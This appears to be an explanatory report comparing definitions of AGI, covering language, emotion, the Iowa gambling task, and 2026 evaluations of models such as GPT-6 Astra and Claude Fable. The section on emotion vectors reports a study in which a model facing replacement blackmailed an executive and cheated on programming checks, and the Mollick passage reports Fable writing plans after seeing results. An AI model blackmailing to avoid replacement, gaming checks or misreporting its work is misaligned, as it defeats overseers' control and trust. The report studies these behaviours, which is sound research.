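People who agree on how many systems can make up an AGI can still disagree about which abilities it must have. They disagree most about language and emotion. Some researchers think a system with a full command of language already has general intelligence. Others require an AGI to have emotions, although they mean quite different things by the word.

### Whether language is enough

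Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language" and suggested that language is an "AGI-complete" task. In computer science, a problem is complete for a class if a good method for solving it would also yield one for every other problem in the class. Language would be complete for thinking in a similar sense, because a system that mastered it could take on any request people can put into words.

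Agüera y Arcas and Norvig set out the argument more fully in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They consider a system narrow if it performs only tasks its engineers chose in advance, however many there are. A language model can attempt a task its designers never imagined, as long as somebody can describe it. Their example is "equiantonyms", an invented word for opposites with the same number of letters. A model given this definition can answer with "love" and "hate" without training on the task.

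In "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that the models of 2023 could competently perform nearly any information task that people can do, that has a measurable result, and that can be posed and answered in ordinary language. The last condition excludes many tasks, such as tying a child's shoelaces or sanding a table until it feels smooth. Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only the useful tasks that can be done through language.

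Agüera y Arcas adds that models can use other programs to make up for their weaknesses, so language gives them access to wider abilities. This makes the claim more plausible, but some of the ability then belongs to the other programs. It also fits the collection view fairly well, since a language model could connect a set of tools by reading a request and passing each part to the right one.

Computer scientists prove that a problem is complete for a class by showing how to convert every other problem in the class into it. Nobody has such a proof for language, so the evidence has to come from what language models do. Agüera y Arcas (2025) writes in *What is Intelligence?* that nobody expected training an excellent next-word predictor to produce "a real AI".

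Fluency alone is not enough. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig mention older chatbots that sometimes fooled judges by changing the subject and repeating a stored passage. "Mastering" language therefore has to mean more than producing good sentences. If it means answering any question well, a system that does so is intelligent almost by definition. The interesting claim is that training on text can produce such a system.

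### Whether language is necessary

Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, has argued that language and thought are separate, citing people who keep their intelligence after losing their language. In one study that she and Rosemary Varley later reviewed, three patients with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, had trouble working out who did what to whom in a sentence such as "the man killed the lion". They could still do subtractions in which the order of the numbers matters, and sums with brackets. Brain scans of healthy people also support her view, since the areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little or not at all to arithmetic.

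This is good evidence that a mind can reason without using language. It is weaker evidence about how a mind learns to reason, because the patients had used language for decades before they lost it. They had presumably been taught arithmetic through spoken language.

The evidence from the patients also doesn't refute Agüera y Arcas's claim that language is sufficient for general ability, because it shows only that language isn't necessary. People who speak well but reason poorly would be better evidence against him, and Fedorenko and colleagues point to genetic disorders that impair reasoning much more than speech. He replies that language models differ from people because the models' linguistic and reasoning abilities are not cleanly separate. That may well be true of these models, but it isn't true of every machine that uses language, since older chatbots were fluent and could hardly reason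 at all.

Few definitions of AGI name language as a requirement in its own right. Pennachin and Goertzel consider the Turing test, conducted entirely in conversation, a sufficient criterion for AGI but not a necessary one. The games in ARC-AGI-3 contain no words. Hendrycks and colleagues give reading and writing a tenth of their total score, so a system without language could not reach 100%. If AGI is instead defined as a set of tools, a set without a translator would miss a useful task. Under both definitions, language is necessary in the same way as mathematics, as one of the things people do. An employer would have another reason to require language, since most jobs begin with someone explaining what to do.

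### Three requirements called emotion

A definition that mentions emotion could be asking for any of three things:

| Requirement | Example | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising and handling emotion in others | Calming an angry customer | Anyone whose list of tasks includes it, as the toolset definition's does |
| States that steer attention and choice | Dropping a minor job when a deadline gets close | Bach, in the design of MicroPsi |
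| Feeling | Being afraid | The 2007 description of a program with worries and feelings |

People can have one of these without the others. A con artist can read a victim's fear without sharing it, and someone who is terrified of spiders may be bad at reading faces.

Definitions differ even on the first requirement. Google DeepMind's ten faculties include social cognition, so dealing with other people is part of general intelligence on that scale. *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, by contrast, argues that AI agents need emotional intelligence in addition to "general intelligence". Legg and Hutter's formula includes none of the three requirements, although an agent that misread people would score lower in any environment that contained them.

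### Handling other people's emotions

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six language models five tests that psychologists designed for people. In two of the tests, the test-taker mainly identifies what a person in a short scene is feeling. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In the other three tests, the test-taker judges what someone should do or think, for example when a colleague who is losing his job starts crying ten minutes before a meeting. Each model took each test ten times, in separate conversations, in December 2024 and January 2025.

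| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding emotions | 78% | 60% |
| Recognising mixed emotions | 85% | 67% |
| Choosing the best response to a bad situation | 78% | 52% |
| Regulating one's own emotions at work | 86% | 56% |
| Managing other people's emotions at work | 75% | 45% |
| Average | 81% | 56% |

The lowest-scoring model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 76%. The highest, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3, averaged 84%.

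The human scores come from when psychologists first tried out the tests, mostly on university students in their early twenties. Experienced nurses might have scored higher. The correct answers came from experts or psychological theories, so a high score partly reflects agreement with the theory, and the models' training data probably included a good deal of psychology.

They may also have read the questions, because the full item lists of three of the tests are public. This doesn't seem to explain the result. The models led by 18 to 26 points on the public tests and by 30 on the test of regulating one's own emotions, whose items are under copyright. (Copyright doesn't keep a text off the internet, of course.)

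Schlegel and colleagues then had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of the tests, and 467 people took both an old and a new version. The two were equally hard on average, with scores of 62% on the originals and 63% on the new versions, but some individual tests differed widely. On one test, people scored 69% on the original and 93% on the new version, and on another they scored 68% and 47%. Still, raters found that only 12% of the new scenarios closely matched an original one, so the model was doing more than rewording.

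The tests leave out much of what makes other people's emotions difficult. They describe each scene in writing with the relevant facts already selected, whereas a real colleague may say "I'm fine" and leave the room. They also measure whether a model knows the best response, not whether it can keep responding well for an hour to someone who keeps shouting. Machines may have an advantage there, since Schlegel and colleagues note that people often perform below their best because they are tired or in a bad mood. The study is strong evidence that language models know a lot about emotions, but weaker evidence that they handle upset people well.

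### Emotion as control

Marvin Minsky treated emotional states as ways of thinking. His 2006 book *The Emotion Machine* argues that each state switches some of the mind's resources on and others off, so an angry person acts faster and plans less. Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher made a related argument in 1981. They argued that robots will have emotions because a robot with many motives and little time in a changing world needs some way to interrupt itself. For example, a robot carrying tea upstairs needs to set that task aside if it sees a toddler at the top step.

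Sloman regarded many emotions as by-products of the interrupting machinery, and did not conclude that engineers should add emotions. He compared these by-products to the unintended behavior of a computer that runs too many programs and spends its time switching between them.

The best-known evidence that people need emotion to choose well comes from a card game, the Iowa gambling task. A player draws 100 cards from four decks, without knowing how many draws there will be, and tries to win as much play money as possible.

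| | Decks A and B | Decks C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Win on each card | $100 | $50 |
| Total losses per 10 cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Net result per 10 cards | −$250 | +$250 |

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, compared healthy players with patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, and measured how much the players sweated. Healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat when about to make a risky choice, before they could say which decks were bad. The patients never began to sweat in advance, and some kept choosing the bad decks even after working out which ones they were.

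According to Bechara, such patients also have difficulty planning a working day and choosing friends, although their intellectual abilities are largely intact. They lose money and social standing through their decisions.

According to Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, experience ties a bodily reaction to each option, and that reaction then discourages or encourages the person when they consider the option again. If this is right, knowledge and reasoning are not enough for good decisions, and a machine with nothing like emotion might identify the best choice but fail to make it.

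### What the card game shows

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players knew more than they had said. The original researchers had asked only broad questions, such as what the player knew about the game. Maia and McClelland asked 20 students to rate each deck and estimate its wins and losses, first after 20 cards and then after every 10. The students' answers favoured the best decks more reliably than their choices did. Almost everyone who chose well could give figures that justified the choice, so an unconscious signal was not needed to explain it.

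In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied that this did not address their hypothesis, which concerns whether an emotional signal is present, regardless of what the player knows. The patients had the knowledge but lacked the signal. The reply is fair because the new study had not tested any patients.

Maia and McClelland (2005) then offered another explanation for the patients' results. The cards come in a fixed order that makes the $100 decks look better at first, so players have to abandon an early preference, which people with this brain damage are often bad at. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reshuffled the decks to remove the early advantage, patients played about as well as healthy people. If missing bodily signals were the problem, reshuffling should not have helped. Maia and McClelland concede that their evidence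 doesn't disprove the hypothesis, and claim only that the data can be explained without it.

Later work has mostly gone against Damasio's version. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, found that players improved after learning about the decks, and that the improvement did not depend on skin responses that distinguished good decks from bad. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, calls the evidence against bodily responses having an important role in producing emotions "rather overwhelming".

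The effects of brain damage also don't reliably show what intelligence needs. The damaged region contains nearly a dozen distinct areas, so an injury could take away emotional reactions and good judgment together even if neither depends on the other. Sloman compared this to a dead car battery, which disables both the horn and the starter even though a car doesn't need a horn to start.

The patients' behaviour can be described without mentioning emotion at all. Let V be a player's estimate of what a deck pays per card, x the result of the latest card, and α a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the latest card counts:

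new V = V + α(x − V)

Suppose a player correctly values a bad deck at −$25 and then draws a card that wins $100 with no loss. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises to −$12.50, and the good decks, at +$25, still look better. With α = 0.9, it jumps to $87.50, and the bad deck looks best. Bechara and colleagues cite an analysis by Stout which found that the patients followed the most recent outcome instead of the whole record. They left the bad decks after a loss, as healthy players do, but went back sooner and more often. A short program with a small α could learn to prefer the good decks without having anything people would call emotion.

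### Value functions

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar connection in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described a man who had lost his emotions through brain damage. The man still spoke well and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions may act as a value function, which in machine learning estimates how well things will turn out from the current situation.

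If V(s) is the estimate for situation s, and an action earns reward r and leads to situation s′, the signal for learning is

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

If a chess player loses a queen and their estimated chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.1, δ is immediately −0.5 (r is zero until the game ends). The player can learn from the mistake without waiting for checkmate. A similar signal would be very useful to an agent that works for weeks before anyone judges the result.

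The comparison is helpful because it gives emotion a role that engineers can build and test. But game-playing programs have had value functions for decades, and in Minsky's, Sloman's and Bach's accounts, an emotional state also changes how the system thinks, for instance by making it search less deeply. Emotion can also make decisions worse. Bechara and colleagues mention tasks in which patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people.

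### Emotion vectors in a language model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for states of this kind inside Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write stories that showed a character feeling the emotion but didn't name it. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. After some cleaning, this gave a vector for each emotion, a direction in the model's activity.

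The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user reported taking a painkiller, activity along the "terrified" vector was higher for a dangerous dose than for a safe one, although the two messages differed by only one digit.

To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the model's activity while it worked:

h′ = h + c·n·v

Here h is the original activity, v is the emotion's direction, n is the typical size of the activity and c is the strength. In one test, the model played an assistant that learns from company emails that another system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" at the same strength lowered it to zero. Adding a little of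 the anger vector made blackmail more common, but adding a lot made the assistant expose the affair to the whole company, which left it with no leverage.

In another test, the model had to write programs to pass checks that it could not pass without cheating. It cheated in about 5% of attempts when the "desperate" vector was strongly suppressed and in about 70% when it was strongly added. The model's written reasoning sometimes showed no sign of desperation even when the added vector had led it to cheat.

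These effects on choice are real and spread across unrelated tasks, so they meet the second requirement. The largest effects came from activity that the researchers added, but the vectors also become active in ordinary use. During one long programming job, the "desperate" vector became more active when the model wrote how much of its text allowance it had already used.

The states are short-lived, however. Someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues found no convincing sign of a lasting mood, although the model can look back at earlier text and recover the emotion from there. The same vectors also represent the emotions of users and fictional characters. In MicroPsi, by contrast, an unmet need belongs to the agent and persists until it is satisfied.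 Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems to partly meet the second requirement. Sofroniew and colleagues make no claim about the third, and they stress that their results do not imply that the model feels anything.

### Whether an AGI has to feel

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig keep feeling out of the definition for two reasons. Nobody knows how to detect consciousness in an intelligent system, and asking the system doesn't help, because developers can train a model to answer either way. Even a good theory of consciousness, they add, would not change how well a system performs any task. Morris and colleagues do not require consciousness either.

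Someone who thinks AGI requires feeling can answer that the second reason is circular, because it works only if AGI is defined by performance. Many ordinary categories depend on something else. A perfect copy of a Vermeer, for example, is not a Vermeer. Someone who uses "AGI" to mean an artificial mind can accept that a system does every job and still deny that it is one. The question is still meaningful when the answer is hard to check. Whether an unresponsive patient is aware matters a great deal, even though doctors can't always tell.

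Even if feeling improves performance, the definition doesn't need a separate clause about it, because tests of performance would reveal any weakness that a lack of feeling caused. A defender of the clause might cite Damasio, who described somatic markers as "a special instance of feelings", to argue that a system without feelings might choose badly. But Damasio allowed that the markers can work without becoming conscious, so even his theory doesn't require them to be felt.

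Another answer is that some work requires feeling. Schlegel and colleagues think that many applications do not, since a chatbot can listen, give advice and help people feel understood whether or not it feels empathy. They are probably right about most customer service. But a widow may want sympathy from someone who has grieved, which a chatbot could not provide however good its replies were. Such cases resemble jury service, which one survey of AI researchers excluded.

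The Vermeer argument is the best of these because it shows that a definition of AGI that includes feeling is coherent. But under such a definition, nobody could tell whether AGI had arrived. It seems more useful to ask separately what a system can do and whether it feels, especially since whether it feels bears on how people ought to treat it, even if it is good at only one thing.

### What a collection could meet

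A collection could meet the language requirement and the first emotional one, and testers could check both with ordinary tasks. One program might detect from a caller's voice that he is upset, another might draft a reply, and a third might speak it. The programs would have to share what they found, because a kind reply in a brisk voice is unlikely to calm the caller. In a plain toolset, the tools could pass separate tests of hearing, writing and speaking, but a person would have to transfer the information between them.

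Testers could check for states that steer attention and choice by giving a system several jobs and then announcing that one deadline has moved from Friday to noon today. They would see whether it drops the minor work, spends less time on details and returns to the other jobs afterwards. If they had access to its internal activity, they could also alter a state directly, as Sofroniew and colleagues did. A collection could pass if every part received information about what had become urgent. An orchestrator could provide this by attaching a priority to each task it sends out, even if none of the other programs had any lasting state of its own. Unconnected tools have no way to share this information.

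There is no accepted test for whether even a single system has feelings, and a collection raises the further question of whether any feelings would belong to its members or to the whole. If every clerk in an office is worried, it doesn't follow that the office itself is worried too. Anyone who requires an AGI to feel would need a view on this question before accepting a network of agents as an AGI.

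## What each definition says of the AI systems of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that people might later date the arrival of AGI to about this time, adding, "I think it might be about this model." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

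Three days later Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the processors, congratulated OpenAI in a post and wrote, "AGI has arrived." The post, quoted in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, mentions the hardware and another 400,000 processors to come but does not define AGI.

It was Huang's second such announcement of the year, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out. The first did have a definition behind it, which Observatory Agent Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026) traces to a test from the podcaster Lex Fridman, in which an AI has to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang cited the viral success of OpenClaw, an AI agent, but an agent's popularity is weak evidence that it could run a company.

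Brockman came closer to a definition in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He asked whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and considered it a detail whether it stores what it learns in its trained parameters or in a scratchpad. He also said that OpenAI wants to build "one AGI, one system" for home and work. Brockman thus had a single system in mind and judged it by its behaviour, above all its learning, but he didn't say how much it has to learn, or how fast.

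### Astra and the proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed, from Turing's imitation game to Nilsson's employment test. Many of the assessments were impossible because nobody had given Astra the test. The only evidence for the imitation game came from earlier GPT models, as did the only evidence for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to produce something its designers can't account for.

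Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports the society's conclusion that the published evidence did not yet show that Astra was AGI. The article adds that an untested ability is not the same as a missing one. Astra might therefore still pass.

The comparison also includes ten tasks that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage chose for a bet at the end of 2024. They agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Some are things ordinary people do, such as following the plot of a new film. Three others are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Forrester objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

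The pass mark strengthens this objection. Only seven tasks remain without those three, so reaching eight requires at least one piece of prize-level work, and nearly every human would fail.

In a comment quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote after Astra's release that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. That may already be out of date. One task is to turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check, and Astra did this for a very hard proof the same month. But the task covers arbitrary proofs from the literature, so one success doesn't establish that Astra can do it in general.

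### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, called a provider adapter, also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The testers ran both at six reasoning settings.

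| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The worst result with the adapter is 34 points above the best one without it. In these games, access to earlier reasoning mattered far more than the reasoning setting.

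ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. Using the same harness also lets testers compare models from different companies on equal terms. But the human players could remember what they had just tried and why, and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares the adapter to such memory. The comparison seems right, so 99.9% is the better measure of what Astra can do as a product. Todd argued in early 2026 that if the right software around a model doesn't exist yet, then neither does AGI, and by the same reasoning, software that does exist should count.

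Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that rival developers can't use Astra's adapter. That is a good reason not to rank other models against the 99.9%, but it is irrelevant to whether Astra learned the games.

A harness can also give a model tools that the human players lacked. In a separate run, Astra could write and execute code, which the players could not do. In one maze game, it built a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving guards. ARC Prize therefore treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Adding to a harness doesn't always help, however. Brockman said that some of the instructions OpenAI had carefully written for its earlier models made Astra perform worse.

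With the adapter and the maximum setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. On these games, Astra learned as efficiently as a person, which is half of ARC Prize's definition of AGI. The other half, being able to learn any skill a person can, is much harder to establish. Because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

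Astra was also expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or at least $170 per game even if it covered all 110 non-public games, compared with about $18 for a person who finished a game. This difference is irrelevant to ARC Prize's definition, which counts experience rather than money, but it would matter to an employer.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

Within days of the two declarations, OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, which shows that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid to infinite speed. About 10,000 agents running an internal model stronger than Astra found the proof in 88 hours, and Astra then put it into a form a computer could check. A mathematician disputes the credit for the method.

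If the system is Astra, it gets credit only for the formalisation. The internal model has shown extraordinary depth in one field, but a proof is little evidence of whether it could handle a customer complaint, and people outside OpenAI couldn't test it.

The system could also be all 10,000 agents. If they had all run for the full 88 hours, they would have used 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of nonstop work by a single agent. Patchwork AGI requires a network that solves tasks none of its members can solve alone. This network probably meets that requirement on this one task given a one-week deadline, but it may not without a deadline, especially if Noam Brown is right that coordination adds little to such breakthroughs.

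Under the toolset definition, the proof brings AGI almost no closer. The average person can't solve open problems in mathematics, so it is easy to supply a tool that matches the average person at that task. A robot that could clean hotel rooms would be more of an advance toward this kind of AGI.

An experiment with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 is a clearer case of a collection that coordinates itself. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes how an engineer asked the model to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. Over eight days, Fable directed more than 1,000 subagents that wrote, tested and reviewed the code, so the engineer did not have to route the tasks. The result starts up on a laptop and has its own drivers, file storage and login screen. But the whole project was software, so it is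 better evidence of scale and organisation than of breadth.

Drexler's list of what a general pool of services should be able to do begins with theoretical physics and biomedical research. Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with different safeguards, accurately predicted the structure of 28 of the 34 protein shells it attempted, which could help biologists deliver gene therapies. Current systems are further from the last item on the list, automating the development of the next generation of AI. Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training, but supervising training is only part of developing a model.

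### Work at a computer

Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders held the models to the standard they would apply to a colleague (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The October round tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65%.

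The result was the same the next month with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests asking them to check their own work would not have been enough.

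A model can average 82% and still fail every task, because an employer may be unable to use an otherwise good report that misses the main finding. This is strong evidence against the claim that these models meet OpenAI's charter definition, although one small research group is a narrow sample of the economy.

It is poor evidence about any definition based on the average person, who would probably do badly at Epoch's work too. Even by the standard of skilled workers, the results are mixed, since two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

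Other tests of office work show large gaps in what AI systems can do. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a model that can fill in forms, update customer records and troubleshoot software. It reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business processes with many steps, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon later scored 53.9%.

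The testing firm Artificial Analysis also found that Astra ranked lower than its predecessor on workplace tasks from 44 occupations. According to Live Science, Astra also did worse in customer support and in reasoning across long documents. The lower rank by itself could mean that competitors had improved.

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he says Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition.

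Mollick asked Fable to launch a business that would need 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming public projects. It read agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. The test shows that Fable can plan a company, but he stopped before the business opened, so it doesn't show whether Fable can run one.

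Fable also wrote an original research paper, which estimated that new company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17% when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Mollick judged the work better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked it to register its plans publicly before starting, but it never did, and it wrote some of them after it had seen earlier results. These are failures of judgement rather than knowledge, similar to the ones Epoch found.

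### Physical work

Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and Astra 29.8% on RoboDojo, in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Fable also did better than most systems built specifically to control robots, which is some evidence for the view that a single general system will replace specialists. In Anthropic's demonstrations, Fable controlled real robots as they solved a puzzle cube, unscrewed a bottle cap and drew a picture.

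Specialist systems are ahead in at least some factories. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Whether that rate matches an average worker's depends on how often people drop or misplace the same parts.

These results are a real advance on robots that struggled with doorknobs, but they cover a small share of physical work. None shows a robot close to being able to make beds, fix pipes and bathe patients in buildings not designed for robots.

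### Those who say AGI is here, and those who deny it

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had arrived because language models could attempt tasks nobody had chosen in advance. Under that definition, later models only improved an existing AGI. Agüera y Arcas told Musser in September 2026 that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence or are asking whether the system is conscious.

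In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argued in the journal Nature that language models already had human-level general intelligence. Their standard is broad competence with enough depth in each area. They don't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either. This standard is fair for judging a mind but low for judging a worker, which explains how they could reach their conclusion even though models released months later still failed Epoch's tests.

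Forrester, a research and advisory company, calls Astra an early form of "competent" AGI because it learns, collaborates and builds tools. Its analysts concede that the learning lasts only for a session and that the collaboration is unreliable, so Astra only partly meets two of the three criteria. Google DeepMind's "competent" level of AGI is much more demanding.

Todd argued in early 2026 that AGI did not exist, judging by Google DeepMind's levels, Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, OpenAI's charter and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's definition, which requires AI to be at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some of his evidence is already out of date. He wrote that nearly everyone was better than AI at managing projects longer than about two days, but Fable's operating system took eight days. His example of organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom may still hold,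 because a contractor can be late, vague or wrong in ways that a subagent usually isn't.

In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh doubts that Astra matches all human cognitive capabilities and expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. He is probably right, but a definition that disqualifies a system for one trivial failure is very strict. Many parents can't solve a puzzle cube that their eight-year-old can. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation, makes the more damaging point that the claims about Astra don't fit OpenAI's own definition.

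### The verdicts side by side

The table applies each definition to the best evidence from any system available in late 2026. "Not shown" means that nobody has run a suitable test or that the results are inconclusive.

| Definition | Verdict | Deciding evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolset: some tool matches an average person at every useful task | Not met | Robots sort parts and handle simple objects | Most everyday physical work |
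| OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most valuable work | Not met | No model met Epoch's employee standard on any task | Finished work that needs no expert to correct it |
| Self-coordinating pool of services | Partly met | Fable 5.2 directed over 1,000 subagents for eight days | Automated development of new AI systems |
| Patchwork AGI | Not shown | The Navier–Stokes agents succeeded together, but in one field | A network that is general although its members are not |
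| Integrated agent with the five abilities | Partly met | Astra explored, learned and planned in unfamiliar games | Improvement that lasts from one job to the next |
| Integrated agent with feelings of its own | Not shown | No test of feeling has general acceptance | A way to tell |
| One system with all ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* | Not shown | GPT-5 scored 57%, and its authors have published no score for Astra | A new score, above all for lasting memory |
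| Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | Not shown | Strong results in mathematics and coding, weaker ones in office work | Tests of most cognitive tasks against skilled adults |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as a person | Met only on the games tested | Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels | Tasks without fixed rules and goals |
| Open-ended ability through language | Met since 2023 | Models attempt tasks that nobody trained them for | Nothing |
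| Expert level at most intellectual computer tasks | Almost met | Fable 5.2's business plan and research paper | Judgement about what to cut, check or redo |

Legg and Hutter's formula has no row because it ranks agents without setting a score for AGI.

Whether the AI systems of 2026 meet the toolset definition depends heavily on whether physical work counts. If the list of useful tasks covered only computer work and the standard remained the average adult, the definition would probably be close to met, since few adults can write software, draft a contract or analyse a data set as well as these models. If the standard were raised to people who do each job for a living, the definition would again not be met, even with physical work left out.

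## How the choice of definition moves the forecast date

AI systems in 2026 already meet some definitions of AGI and are far from meeting others, so a forecast date means little until the forecaster says which definition it uses. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027" and does not define the term. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could grade that prediction a year from now. Benaich graded last year's ten predictions, counting two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. But without a definition of AGI, he could defend almost any grade for this one.

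### A rule of consistency

Suppose that a toolset definition and a single-system definition list the same tasks, compare machines with the same people and set the same limit on cost. A single system that qualifies is then also a toolset of one, so the toolset date can't be later. For every year y, a consistent forecaster has to accept that

P(toolset AGI by y) ≥ P(single-system AGI by y)

Forecasters can easily break this rule without noticing. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a single system will qualify by 2030 and, when asked about toolsets a week later, gives a 30% chance that a toolset will qualify by then. Because a single system that qualifies also counts as a qualifying toolset, the two forecasts imply a −10% chance that a toolset will qualify without a single system doing so.

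Someone could profit from this without knowing anything about AI. They buy a ticket from the forecaster for 30 cents that pays $1 if a toolset qualifies by 2030, and sell the forecaster a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if a single system does. They start 10 cents ahead and can't end up with less:

| What exists by 2030 | Toolset ticket | Single-system ticket | Total with the 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
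| A qualifying single system | +$1 | −$1 | +$0.10 |
| A qualifying toolset only | +$1 | $0 | +$1.10 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | +$0.10 |

The forecaster could fix the problem by raising the toolset figure to 55%. That leaves a 15% chance that in 2030 there will be a tool for every task but no single system that can do them all. Requiring one system instead of a collection therefore lowers the forecast probability for 2030 by 15 percentage points.

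Some forecasts appear to break the rule only because their two dates cover different tasks. Someone who expects one general system in 2029 and a tool for every useful task in 2040 may be thinking of computer work for the first date and physical work such as plumbing for the second. The two dates are then compatible, but they don't show whether one system is harder to build than many.

If meeting one definition guarantees meeting another, a forecaster should not expect the first to be met before the second. Adding tasks to a definition, raising its human standard or lowering its permitted cost can therefore delay the forecast date but never bring it forward. This holds only within one person's forecasts, because an optimist may well expect a demanding kind of AGI before a pessimist expects a less demanding one.

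### Metaculus's two questions

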